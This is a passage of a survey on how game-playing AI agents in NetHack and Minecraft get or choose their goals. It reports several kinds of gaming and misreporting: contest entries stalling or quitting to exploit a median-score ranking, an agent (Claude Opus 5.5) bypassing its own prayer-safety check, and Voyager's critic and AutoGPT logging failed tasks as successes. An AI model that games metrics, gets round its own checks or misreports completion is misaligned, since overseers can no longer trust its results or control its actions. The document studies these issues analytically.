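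Over 144 days, 483 entrants registered and sent in 631 submissions. During the development phase, each submission played 512 games within two hours. The best entries then played 4,096 games each in a test phase. The $20,000 in prize money included separate awards for programs that used a neural network and programs that did not.

Hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. Even RAPH relied heavily on written rules and used its trained network only when a monster was near. The highest score in a single game by a hand-written program was about five times the highest by a neural entry. The neural entries still improved on the 2020 baseline, with a median score nearly five times as high.

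Hambro and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to knowledge and memory. A programmer who knows the game can write a routine to find a particular town or remember where the hero left an object, while a neural network has to discover such behaviour from rewards that may come thousands of steps later. According to the NetHack Challenge's *NeurIPS 2021 Report*, both winning teams that used hand-written methods had planned to enter the neural category but switched because those methods scaled much better.

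No entry came close to winning. The organisers ran more than half a million evaluation games without an ascension, and AutoAscend's median score was just above a beginner's by the standards of the players' wiki. It did far better with strong characters. About one in twenty of its Valkyries passed 30,000 points, and a similar share reached the tenth dungeon level, though usually not in the same game. Bots for older versions of NetHack had often made progress by exploiting bugs that the developers later removed. Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had ascended in the version used for the competition.

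Many entries were clearly built to rank well. Some kept the hero on the first levels to accumulate points. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters but probably caused many deaths from hunger, since a hero who does not explore runs out of food. Other entries stopped playing once they reached a certain score. The best neural entry, which showed signs of this, ended 46% of its games by quitting. Stopping saved time and did little to lower an entry's rank, because entries were ranked by median score, and extra points in a game already above the median do not change the median.

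The organisers wanted programs that could ascend, but in practice their ranking rewarded a reliable, middling score, so the teams sensibly aimed for that. In their report, the organisers acknowledged that score and ascension are not always well aligned and suggested that future contests might need a different objective.

### How AutoAscend ranked its subgoals

AutoAscend has one part that keeps track of the game and another that selects actions. The first records the layout of every level visited, the age of corpses, the contents of the hero's bag and much else. The second consists of routines, which its programmers called strategies, for tasks such as exploring a level, fighting or solving a puzzle. A strategy usually takes many moves to finish, and the programmers specified when another could interrupt it.

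Suppose the hero is exploring a new level in good health and a jackal comes into view. The combat strategy interrupts the exploration strategy and scores 34 possible actions using a formula written by the programmers. The hero can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that keeps many monsters away. The program carries out the action with the highest score. If the hero's health then falls too low, the emergency healing strategy interrupts the fight, and the hero drinks a potion, casts a spell or prays. Afterwards the program checks the situation again and resumes the fight if the jackal is still there. If not, it can return to exploring.

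The order is therefore healing, then combat, then exploration. A person in danger also drops whatever they were doing, and in some theories emotions such as fear cause this interruption. In AutoAscend, interruptions come from conditions that the programmers wrote and adjusted throughout the competition.

Its rules for eating have a similar order. The hero eats fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full. If there are none, the hero eats rations from the pack, but only when hungry or worse. As a last resort, the hero prays when close to fainting, if at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer. The team found that these rules improved results significantly, especially for characters who are poor fighters.

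The hero fainted from hunger in about 93% of the winning bot's games and died during a faint in 32% of them. The rule that delays prayer until the last stage of hunger may have contributed to this. The program could not find out whether praying earlier would have worked better, because it could not revise its own rules.

AutoAscend chooses its subgoals and switches between them more flexibly than many agents that learn. But its programmers wrote the list of strategies, the tests for when each one is finished and the order of priority, and the program supplied only the facts of the current game. XLand's agent chose between options using a learned prediction of reward, so training could change its preferences, while AutoAscend's stayed as its programmers had written them. In early 2024, *diff History for Neural Language Agents* still ranked AutoAscend above every other NetHack agent.

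### Measuring progress by the chance of winning

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of six games for testing language models, replaced NetHack's score with a measure based on human games. They used two facts about each game: the deepest dungeon level the hero reached, d, and the hero's highest experience level, e, which rises as the hero defeats monsters. From a large record of games played by people, they worked out how often players who reached each level went on to ascend. An agent's progress is then

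progress = 100 × max(p(d), q(e))

where p(d) is the share of human games reaching dungeon level d that ended in ascension, and q(e) is the same share for experience level e. The starting levels count as 0 and ascension counts as 100. A result of 20% does not mean that the agent has completed a fifth of the game. It means that when people got that deep, or became that experienced, about one in five of them won.

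This measure is closer to what researchers care about than the score, since collecting gold no longer counts. But the percentages describe human players, who have usually become strong by the time they reach a deep level. An agent that rushes downstairs with a weak hero gets the same credit for depth, although its chance of winning may be close to zero. Its low experience level does not reduce the result, because the formula takes the higher of the two numbers.

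Paglieri and colleagues told the models to get as far as possible in the game, explained the commands, and gave a few tips, such as looking for the stairs down. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average score, about 1.5%, and several models scored exactly 0. In the best single game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the third dungeon level. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answered that rotten food is dangerous and that climbing the stairs on the first level ends the game, but it still ate rotten food and climbed those stairs when it played. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not fully explain these results.

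### Language model agents in 2026

Such failures happen partly because a model that chooses every step has to make thousands of small decisions correctly. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) therefore gave language models 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring, fighting at close range, picking up armour or making an emergency escape. The model picks a skill, and ordinary code carries it out. The skill returns control to the model when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health.

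As in AutoAscend, programmers wrote the routines, or skills, and the conditions for interrupting them, but here a language model decides which one comes next. Across 14 models, average progress rose from 0.69% with single steps to 1.98% with skills, and the average cost of a game fell from $4.35 to $0.59. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% without them, but it was still far from winning.

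Cupiał and colleagues also tested combinations of skills and single steps, because no skill library can cover everything that happens in NetHack. Models with both did almost as well as models with skills alone, and they generally coped better when the researchers removed some of the skills. In the recorded games, an agent could use single steps to escape a situation that no skill handled, then return to the skills. The researchers then trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning. The models that used skills gained 7.2 times as much depth on average as those that used single steps. The reward was again the change in the game's score, even though the researchers note that score and winning do not always go together.

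*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtained much higher results by giving agents a better memory. A log recorded every observation, action and outcome, and the agents wrote code to search it when they needed something, instead of trying to keep it all in view. Each agent played five games in a row, and the log carried over between games. GPT-5.6's best game of the five averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%.

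The best game reached 40.8%. The highest result on BALROG's public leaderboard, where agents have no such memory or tools, was 20.6%, from the best of five games by GPT-6 Astra. Some of the difference arises because all five games in a series used the same random seed, which determines how the game generates its dungeon, so the agent could use what it had learned about that dungeon. Even so, GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in the first game of one series, when it had no earlier games to learn from.

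The score of 40.8% was higher than that of any other public run that Fox and colleagues knew of. Ascension, which wins the game, would count as 100%, so none of these language model agents had won. The best had reached a point from which about two in five human players go on to win.

Fox and colleagues gave the agent more specific instructions than BALROG's original request to get as far as possible. They told it to maximise its chance of eventually ascending by surviving, gaining experience and useful equipment, and descending when prepared. They added that "depth matters, but so do survival, experience, and equipment". The measure counts only depth or experience, whichever gives the higher number, so an agent that followed the instructions might sometimes pass up a quick gain in its result. Fox and colleagues also warned the agent against resting near enemies and explained when to eat and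 what prayer could do.

The designers were again partly responsible for the interruptions. The agent could submit up to 30 moves at once, but the program running the game stopped the sequence if the hero was hurt, a new monster appeared or the dungeon level changed. The model then had to work out what to do, whereas AutoAscend's programmers had written a response for each of these situations.

### An agent that writes its own rules

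*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) went further and let agents write rules for themselves to use in later rounds of play. The language model's weights stayed fixed. Between rounds, the same model read the records of its games and revised a set of files containing instructions, strategies, notes and working programs. It started the next round with no memory except those files, so any lasting improvement had to come from what it had written.

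Six models took part in the NetHack experiment, each playing ten new games in every round. The rounds ran from 0 to 40, which makes 2,460 games in total. The hero was always a dwarf Valkyrie. A game could last up to 50,000 actions or two hours of active play, and every model had an expert's guide to the game from the start. These are the average scores at the beginning and end:

| Model | Rounds 0–2 | Rounds 36–40 |
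|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,019 | 5,831 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 showed a clear and lasting gain. Easier dungeons in later rounds probably don't explain this, because all six models played the same ten games in each round and the others did not improve in the same way. Most of the gain had come by round 11, after about $1,070 of learning. After that, round averages ranged from 3,518 to 16,689. Each model went through the process only once, so the experiment cannot show how often another run of Opus 5.5 would improve as much. It also does not separate the benefit of experience from that of extra computing time spent writing better tools.

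Opus 5.5's final average is slightly higher than AutoAscend's 5,300, but the two figures measure different things. AutoAscend's is a median over all roles, including the weakest, while Opus 5.5's average comes from one of the easiest roles. A few excellent games can also raise an average considerably. In round 10, three of the ten games supplied 69% of the points.

Opus 5.5 settled early on its main strategy, which was to look for a digging tool and use it to go deeper or, without one, to kill monsters for experience first. The three high-scoring games in round 10 came mostly from killing monsters first. Later revisions mainly added safeguards after particular failures. Opus 5.5 wrote these priorities itself and could change them based on what happened, whereas people wrote AutoAscend's.

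One safeguard concerned prayer. In round 1, the hero dug down to the eleventh dungeon level while still at experience level 1. With 3 of 18 health points left, the agent prayed and the hero died, with a score of 576. The agent had already written a control program that refused risky prayers, but it had bypassed the program by sending keystrokes directly to the game. After that round, it added a rule to pray only through the control program. In round 10, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, with the hero at 8 of 94 health points. The prayer restored the hero to full health, and the game ended with 25,822 points. In later rounds, the agent sometimes bypassed the check again and died while praying.

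The fatal game in round 1 scored poorly, but BALROG's formula would have given it full credit for reaching the eleventh level, as if a typical human player had got there. The score gives too little credit for a reckless descent and BALROG's measure gives too much, so an agent revising its strategy to improve on one measure could reach different conclusions from an agent using the other.

An agent can also write rules that are wrong without noticing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a route-planning program that treated an open door as a wall, because the two can look the same on the text screen. In one game in round 10, the agent kicked the open door, concluded that there was no way out of the level, and finished with 119 points. Opus 5.5 had written a control program that also got stuck at that door, but it set the program aside, used one of the game's own commands to travel to a square beyond the door,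 and scored 15,718.

Singh and colleagues let the agents decide which tools, notes and strategies to create, keep or delete. They gave the agents the same opening instruction in every round, which was to improve their score. Opus 5.5 could decide to gain experience before descending, and later reverse that decision, but the researchers had already decided what counted as an improvement.

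## Minecraft with set tasks: diamonds, task lists and milestone rewards

NetHack has a built-in way to win, though researchers have mostly rewarded agents for something else. Minecraft has no goal that players must pursue, so researchers had to choose one before they could train an agent in it. From 2019, they usually chose obtaining a diamond.

### The game and its tools

Minecraft generates a new world for each game from one-metre blocks, with forests, deserts, mountains, oceans and caves. Players can break most blocks and place them elsewhere. In survival mode they also have to eat, avoid falls and lava, and survive the night, when hostile creatures appear. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, count about 30 kinds of creature and more than 350 recipes for making items.

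Many recipes require items from other recipes, and this chain of dependencies is the game's technology tree, or tech tree. Players start by breaking a tree with their bare hands. They turn the logs into planks and sticks, and use these to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore. After smelting the ore into ingots in a furnace, players can make an iron pickaxe, which can mine the diamonds deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second, to get a diamond.

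A diamond is a practical objective for researchers because it is rare, getting one takes a long series of steps, and a program can check for it in the player's inventory. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that many other tasks are possible and describe the diamond as a first step.

### From contests to task lists

The MineRL Diamond Competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 set agents a fixed objective in Minecraft, to obtain a diamond. The organisers supplied recordings of expert players for the agents to learn from, and an environment that rewarded them for 12 items on the way to a diamond, with larger rewards for more valuable items.

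Hafner and colleagues found a flaw in the success check when people played the environment by hand. The episode ended as soon as the player broke a block of diamond ore. The diamond sometimes falls to the ground instead of going straight into the inventory, so many successful attempts ended before the player could pick it up and earn the reward. Later contests in the series moved to a wider range of tasks.

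OpenAI's Video PreTraining, or VPT (2022), relied much more on human play. The company paid contractors to play for about 2,500 hours while it recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a program to infer a player's key presses from video alone, then ran that program on 270,000 hours of gameplay from the web. The agent then learned to imitate the players.

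At this stage VPT had no reward function and received no goal. It did what players in the videos tended to do in similar situations, so any apparent aims came from the players. Imitation alone did not take it far up the tech tree, even after extra training on videos of the early game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that this version made sticks in 53% of hour-long episodes. It occasionally picked up stone or iron, but only by accident, such as when a monster exploded or it came across a chest. OpenAI's next stage of training added 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning aimed at diamonds, and the resulting agent obtained diamonds and made diamond pickaxes.

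MineDojo, also from 2022, offered many tasks instead of one. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes it as combining tasks stated in ordinary language with videos, wiki pages and community posts that an agent can learn from. A later collection, MCU (2025), contains 3,382 short tasks. These collections include many more goals than obtaining a diamond, but as in XLand, the agent is still given each goal.

### Twelve milestones on the way to a diamond

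DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without any recordings of human play. Hafner and colleagues released it in 2023, and Nature published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 has three neural networks: a world model that predicts what will follow from an action, a critic that estimates how much reward the predicted situation will lead to, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates, while the agent keeps playing the real game to collect new experience.

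The team trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. An episode ended when the player died or after 30 minutes. Some actions were easier than in the ordinary game. For example, the agent could craft an item with a single action and break a block without holding a key down for long.

The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of these items:

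1. log
2. plank
3. stick
4. crafting table
5. wooden pickaxe
6. cobblestone
7. stone pickaxe
8. iron ore
9. furnace
10. iron ingot
11. iron pickaxe
12. diamond

It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for its first log and another 1 for turning it into four planks. A crafting table takes four planks, and a wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks, which take two more planks to make. The agent therefore needs at least three logs, but the second and third earn nothing. It has to learn to collect them because they lead to the rewards for the table and the pickaxe. Similarly, only the first piece of cobblestone earns 1, but a stone pickaxe takes three pieces and a furnace takes eight.

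The recipes leave the agent little choice about the order of the milestones. It can build the furnace before or after it finds iron ore, but it needs both to make an ingot. Its inputs include the largest number of each item it has held during the episode, which indicates the milestones it has passed. Once it has a diamond, a second one earns no reward and only the small rewards for health remain, whereas a person might go on to build a house.

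All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training. Three other learning algorithms with the same rewards never did, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to succeed without human recordings or a curriculum of the kind Kanitscheider and co-authors used in 2021. But by the end of training, it obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average total reward was 9.1, which corresponds roughly to having iron ore and a furnace but no smelted iron.

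### What would happen without the milestones

Hafner and colleagues did not report a run without the milestones, but the reward function and the discount factor suggest what would happen. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it would almost certainly not make an iron pickaxe and find a diamond within 30 minutes. If only the diamond earned a reward, nearly every episode would therefore earn no reward apart from the one for hearts.

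Even a lucky find would teach the agent little about how to begin. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward of 1 that is t steps away is worth 0.997ᵗ now. At 20 steps per second, this gives:

| Time until the reward | Steps | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 | 0.55 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 0.03 |
| 20 minutes | 24,000 | about 5 × 10⁻³² |

At the start of an episode, a diamond 20 minutes away is worth almost nothing to the agent. The milestones solve this by rewarding the agent soon after many of its useful decisions. An agent looking for its first log is therefore learning to get a log, and the diamond has almost no influence on what it does.

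If the designers also removed the diamond reward and left only the rewards for health, an agent that starts with full health could earn a total of zero at best, because it can recover no more hearts than it has lost. It would have a reason to avoid injury but no reason to collect anything, so digging a hole and staying in it might work very well.

Without milestone rewards, the world model would still learn from whatever the agent saw, since predicting images requires no reward. In a separate test on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that this kind of learning contributed more to Dreamer's performance than learning to predict rewards did. The agent might thus learn a good deal about how Minecraft works, and it would also get a small bonus for varying its actions, which is part of the training method. But it would have no reason to prefer a diamond to a block of dirt, because that preference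 came from the designers' list of milestones.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in September 2025, learned Minecraft only from 2,541 hours of recordings by the VPT contractors and never played the game during training. First, a world model learned to predict how the screen would change after each action. The researchers then used events logged in the recordings to mark where players had completed any of 20 tasks. From these examples, the agent learned to imitate the players on a given task and to predict when the task's reward would arrive. Finally, it practised the tasks inside the world model.

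No real game was running during this practice, so a trained part of the network estimated from the imagined events whether the agent had earned the reward. The researchers still defined success, since they had chosen the 20 tasks and the events that counted as completing them.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. Its only input was the screen image, and it acted through mouse and keyboard controls. A fixed sequence of prompts guided it through the intermediate tasks, so it did not have to decide when to stop collecting wood and start looking for iron. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes.

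This was well ahead of the version of VPT that learned only by imitation, though Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of the data. An agent built from Google's Gemma 3 model and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The difference between Dreamer 4's 0.7% and DreamerV3's 0.4% is much less meaningful, because Dreamer 4 had human examples and twice as long per episode, while DreamerV3 could practise in the real game and craft items with a single action.

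Hafner and colleagues list "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as future work. An agent that could do this would choose its own subgoals, but someone else would still set the long task.

### What the 2026 projects test

Language models do much of the planning in four projects from 2026. None of these projects scores the agent's choice of final goal, but they differ in how much the agent must work out.

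*MineEvolve* presents a method for climbing the tech tree and tests it on 70 tasks from the MCU collection. A language model divides each task into subgoals, and a separately trained controller carries them out. After each subgoal, the system records changes in the inventory, the type of any failure, and whether the agent is stuck. It turns successes into reusable skills and repeated failures into remedies, such as clearing a block that is in the way. If the agent gets stuck, the language model rewrites the unfinished part of the plan. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, it completed 55% of the tasks overall:

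| Task group | Number of tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 11 | 99% |
| Stone | 10 | 95% |
| Iron | 16 | 60% |
| Redstone (circuits) | 6 | 36% |
| Armour | 13 | 29% |
| Diamond | 7 | 19% |
| Gold | 7 | 17% |

On the harder groups, with a different planner, full records raised the success rate to 37%, from 27% with records of only success or failure. The diamond result is only loosely comparable with Dreamer 4's much lower one, because the diamond group includes making, repairing and trading for items as well as mining diamonds, and the agent receives its position, health and inventory as data. Like the NetHack agent that wrote its own rules, this one can revise how it pursues a task but not which task it pursues.

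*MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested open-world exploration by leaving steps out of the instructions. For example, an agent asked to mine a certain block may first have to work out that it needs a tool. The team started from the MCU collection and removed tasks that depended heavily on Minecraft's peculiar rules, which left 1,497. Language model agents combined these into longer tasks, and people checked the results and kept 813, each with one to four steps. The agent has three minutes, and fixed rules check each step, for instance by looking for an item in the inventory.

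Ju and colleagues calculate a task's difficulty from the 14 abilities it may require, such as recognising objects, causal reasoning and jumping. At each step, they count how many steps so far, including that one, have required each ability. The difficulty is the root mean square of all these counts. A single step requiring two abilities scores √(2/14), or about 0.38. Adding a second step that depends on the first and requires the same two abilities raises the score to √(10/28), or about 0.60. Most models succeeded about half as often on the difficult tasks as on the easy ones.

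Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 41% overall. It completed 78% of the one-step tasks but only 12% of the four-step ones. It had helped to build the benchmark, and the human reviewers judged the tasks by watching its attempts, which may have favoured it slightly. Its most common failure was in navigation. It misunderstood the goal in about a tenth of the failed steps. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can work out what to do next, but only to carry out an instruction it has been given.

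The goals in *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) come from people playing alongside the agent. Eight experienced players made 44 requests, such as fetching a pickaxe from a place they had told the agent to remember. The agent shows the player a short plan, may ask one question if something is unclear ("iron or diamond?"), and then acts. If a step fails, the player decides whether to retry, go back or change the request. GPT-4o failed 71 of the 216 steps it attempted, or 33%. Most of the failures the researchers describe came from faulty code or problems with tools and inventory. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was the only model tested, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. A step succeeds if it passes checks written in advance, and an agent earns no credit for suggesting something better to do.

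In the benchmark that comes closest to scoring a choice, agents must discover a mechanism and then build with it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, had agents build circuits from redstone, Minecraft's equivalent of electrical wiring. A task might be to light 64 lamps at once, or to light several groups in a given order. A redstone signal starts at a strength of at most 15 and loses 1 with every block it travels. A repeater restores it to full strength, but works in only one direction and adds a delay. Simple wiring may be enough for four lamps, but for larger circuits the agent has to discover these effects. It can test its circuit by pressing a button up to 50 times per task.

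The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 26% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 52.5% when Zhou and colleagues gave it hints about what to investigate, such as the direction in which signals flow, without revealing the answer. Adding a second agent that ran controlled experiments and recorded the findings raised the rate to 64%, but no model solved the hardest level even with all this help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those tested in this study or by Ju and colleagues, so both sets of results probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

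The agents did much better with hints, which suggests that they often failed to ask the right question. Zhou and colleagues caution that a hint also reveals that there is something to discover, so the gain doesn't measure only the ability to ask good questions. Asking a good question is still a subgoal in this test, because the question counts only if it helps to light the lamps. An agent that used its 50 attempts to discover a different mechanism, and built a working clock with it, would score zero.

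## Voyager: a language model proposes its own tasks in Minecraft

Voyager, a language model agent from 2023, proposes its own tasks in Minecraft, whereas people choose the tasks in diamond contests and task collections. In the system, described by Wang, Xie and colleagues in *Voyager* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 suggests a task, writes a program to do it, judges whether the program worked, and then suggests another. GPT-4's weights stay fixed, so the agent improves only by accumulating programs and a record of past tasks.

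In the lecture slides *VOYAGER*, Xie (2023) contrasts this with supervised play, in which a person praises the agent for finishing a task and assigns the next one. Xie then asks, "Why not let the agent propose the task itself?"

Voyager picks each task it attempts, but the researchers gave GPT-4 a standard for choosing, and GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. It is therefore hard to tell how much GPT-4's proposals respond to the agent's situation and how much they repeat what people have written about the game.

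### From an inventory to the next task

Voyager receives the game as text instead of images. Before each proposal, a program lists the agent's inventory, equipment, position, health and hunger, the time of day, the type of landscape, and the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-4 reasons in writing about the agent's progress, then names a single task.

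Wang and colleagues give an example in which the agent's inventory holds four cobblestones, a furnace, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, seven oak planks, six blocks of dirt, four pieces of raw iron and one piece of coal. The obvious upgrade is an iron pickaxe, which takes three iron ingots and two sticks. The agent has no ingots, so a sensible proposal would be to smelt three pieces of raw iron in the furnace.

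To carry out such a task, the system searches its library for the five stored programs that seem most relevant. GPT-4 then writes a plan and a JavaScript function, which can call functions that the researchers prepared for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. Suppose it calls the smelting function to make two ingots with one piece of coal. The version of this function given to GPT-4 uses one piece of fuel per item, so it would stop with an error after the first ingot. GPT-4 would receive the error and could switch to planks in its next attempt.

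After each attempt, a second call to GPT-4 acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's final state, then assesses whether the agent succeeded and gives advice if it failed. In this case, three ingots in the inventory would count as success. The critic's instructions include an example in which an agent was supposed to make a wooden pickaxe but still has only a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks. The correct verdict is failure, with advice to make the pickaxe at the table using three planks and two sticks.

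If the critic reports success, the system saves the function as a skill, along with a short description that later searches can match against new tasks. One saved skill smelts five pieces of raw iron. It checks whether the agent has a furnace, makes one if necessary, places the furnace in a free space next to the agent and starts smelting. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill was among the top five results 96.5% of the time.

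If four attempts fail, the system adds the task to the list of failures and prompts GPT-4 for a new one. GPT-4 can propose the failed task again later. If the agent dies, it revives nearby with everything it was carrying, so attempting a dangerous task puts little at risk. Voyager's agent therefore doesn't have to consider whether a goal is worth the risk of losing the whole game, as a NetHack player does.

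Once the agent has its three ingots and some planks for sticks, the language model is likely to propose making an iron pickaxe. Xie's slides show a longer series of tasks, including getting a wood log, making a furnace, hunting a cow, cooking steak, fighting a zombie and making a diamond sword.

### What the prompt decides in advance

The instructions for proposing tasks are written as a player's request to an assistant. They begin with the player's "ultimate goal", which is to "discover as many diverse things as possible", to complete the widest possible range of tasks and to play Minecraft better than anyone else. Voyager's designers wrote this goal, and GPT-4 cannot replace it. All of Voyager's proposals serve this goal, whereas some later agents have prompts that name no task at all.

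Eight rules follow, which amount to these:

1. Act as a mentor and base the next task on the player's learning progress.
2. Be specific about what to collect, craft or kill.
3. Name one task in a short form, such as "Mine", "Craft", "Smelt", "Kill", "Cook" or "Equip" followed by an item or creature.
4. Don't propose anything too hard for the player's present resources and skills.
5. Propose something novel and interesting. The player should look for rare resources, upgrade to better materials and not keep doing the same thing.
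6. Repeat a task only if a harder one requires it.
7. Don't propose building or digging a shelter, even at night.
8. Avoid tasks whose success the player's status cannot confirm, including all placing, building, planting and trading.

The fourth and fifth rules resemble the filters that chose XLand's training tasks, which also rejected tasks that were too hard or too easy. XLand's designers set numerical thresholds, while Voyager's designers wrote the rules in ordinary words and left GPT-4 to judge what is interesting or too hard in a given situation. This gives the model more influence over the choice of tasks than the XLand agent had. "Learning progress" has a looser meaning here than it usually has in research on curricula. Voyager only gives GPT-4 the lists of completed and failed tasks, and doesn't calculate how fast the agent's success on a task is changing.

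Wang and colleagues describe the curriculum as driven by curiosity. Voyager looks for new things because its prompt contains an instruction to do so. It has no reward function, so it has no intrinsic motivation in the sense of a reward computed from its own learning.

The seventh rule excludes building a shelter, which many human players do on their first evening, when hostile creatures start to appear. The researchers wrote the reason in the first person, on the agent's behalf: "I don't want to stay in one place." An agent that follows this rule may look adventurous, but its behaviour is not evidence that GPT-4 would prefer exploring to building a shelter.

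The eighth rule shows how a success check can limit the goals an agent can set. The critic works from text, so it cannot see whether a building is finished. The ban is broader than it needs to be, though. In one of the critic's own worked examples, the agent plants a wheat seed, and the critic can confirm this from the list of nearby blocks. Wang and colleagues also had people do the critic's job or propose the steps, and with this help Voyager built a house and a portal to another part of the game.

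The designers also limited the information GPT-4 received when proposing a task. At first the prompt includes only the agent's equipment, position, nearby blocks and a few kinds of item, such as wood, coal and pickaxes. Nearby creatures are added after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen. If the agent had the example inventory before completing seven tasks, GPT-4 would have to infer the raw iron from the list of past tasks, because iron is not among the items included at the start. Until fifteen tasks were complete, it could not use the hunger bar to propose food for a starving agent.

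After fifteen tasks, GPT-4 also receives background advice from GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, which generates five to ten questions about the agent's situation and answers them, optionally using pages from a Minecraft wiki. The sample questions in GPT-3.5's instructions include how to obtain diamond ore, why a stone pickaxe is better than a wooden one, and what to do after making a wooden pickaxe. The sample proposal in GPT-4's instructions is to obtain a wood log when the inventory is empty. The prompts therefore contain several steps of Minecraft's tech tree before the agent has done anything.

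### Three runs

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times and compared it with three other language model agents. They told the other agents to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Their lists of what each agent collected give these totals:

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 |

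Voyager obtained an average of about 63 items in 160 rounds of prompting, which the researchers calculated was 3.3 times as many as the next best agent. It also travelled 2.3 times as far and reached stages of the tech tree up to 15.3 times faster. It obtained diamonds and made a diamond sword in only one run, the third. This result is hard to compare with Dreamer 4's, because Voyager had ready-made functions for mining and crafting and received exact data about nearby blocks.

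The comparison with AutoGPT does not isolate the benefit of letting an agent choose its own tasks. AutoGPT also used GPT-4 to break its broad objective into smaller tasks, and it made a new plan if three tasks in a row yielded no new item. Unlike Voyager, it had no skill library or critic. It counted a task as complete if its code ran without an error, even if the agent had obtained nothing.

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Voyager to see which ones mattered. Without the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. Without the skill library, its progress tended to level off later in the run. The full system, in which GPT-4 wrote the code, found 5.7 times as many items as a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code and GPT-4 still proposed and checked the tasks. Good task proposals were therefore much less useful when the agent was worse at carrying them out.

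Two experiments replaced Voyager's task proposals. In the first, the system picked each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, and the agent discovered 93% fewer items. Random selection can assign the agent a diamond sword before it has a wooden pickaxe. The result therefore shows that order matters in Minecraft, but it is much weaker evidence that the order has to respond to the agent's situation.

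The second replacement was a curriculum that the researchers wrote by hand, with ten steps from mining three logs to mining one diamond. With it, the agent also collected fewer kinds of items than with GPT-4's proposals. But the researchers designed the curriculum to reach a diamond, while the experiment measured variety. A person who wanted variety would have written a different list, with fishing, cooking and sheep in it. The comparison therefore cannot show that GPT-4 is better than people at designing a curriculum for Voyager's goal.

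In a more informative comparison, GPT-4 would have written a long list of varied tasks before the game began, and the agent would have worked through them with the same critic and skill library. If this version had done as well as Voyager, it would have shown that choosing tasks to suit the agent's circumstances added little.

### Tasks that cannot be done

GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in Minecraft at the time. The system had no special way to handle impossible tasks. After four failed attempts, it would add the task to a list the prompt calls "Failed tasks that are too hard", which implies that the agent might manage it with more experience.

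The error is slight evidence that GPT-4 was not only reciting. Minecraft had copper, and it had iron and golden swords, so a model that had learned the general pattern could easily extend it to a copper sword. But GPT-4 may have learned about copper equipment from the many unofficial additions that players have written for the game. The same proposal would now be a valid goal, because Minecraft has since added these items. Viberg (2025), in *Play The Copper Age today*, announced an update on 30 September 2025, and Minecraft's official change log lists a copper sword and a copper chestplate among the additions.

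GPT-4 also made mistakes when carrying out tasks. It tended to use cobblestone, which doesn't burn, as fuel, and it called functions that the researchers had not provided. The critic could be wrong as well. In one case it didn't recognise that string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider.

The critic can also mark a failed task as a success, because it receives the final inventory without the earlier one. *Voyager LLM paper notes* (2023) reproduces an example in which the task is to mine five coal ores and the agent has five pieces of coal. An agent that already had the coal could pass this check without mining anything. The false success would then go on the list of completed tasks, making GPT-4 less likely to propose the task again.

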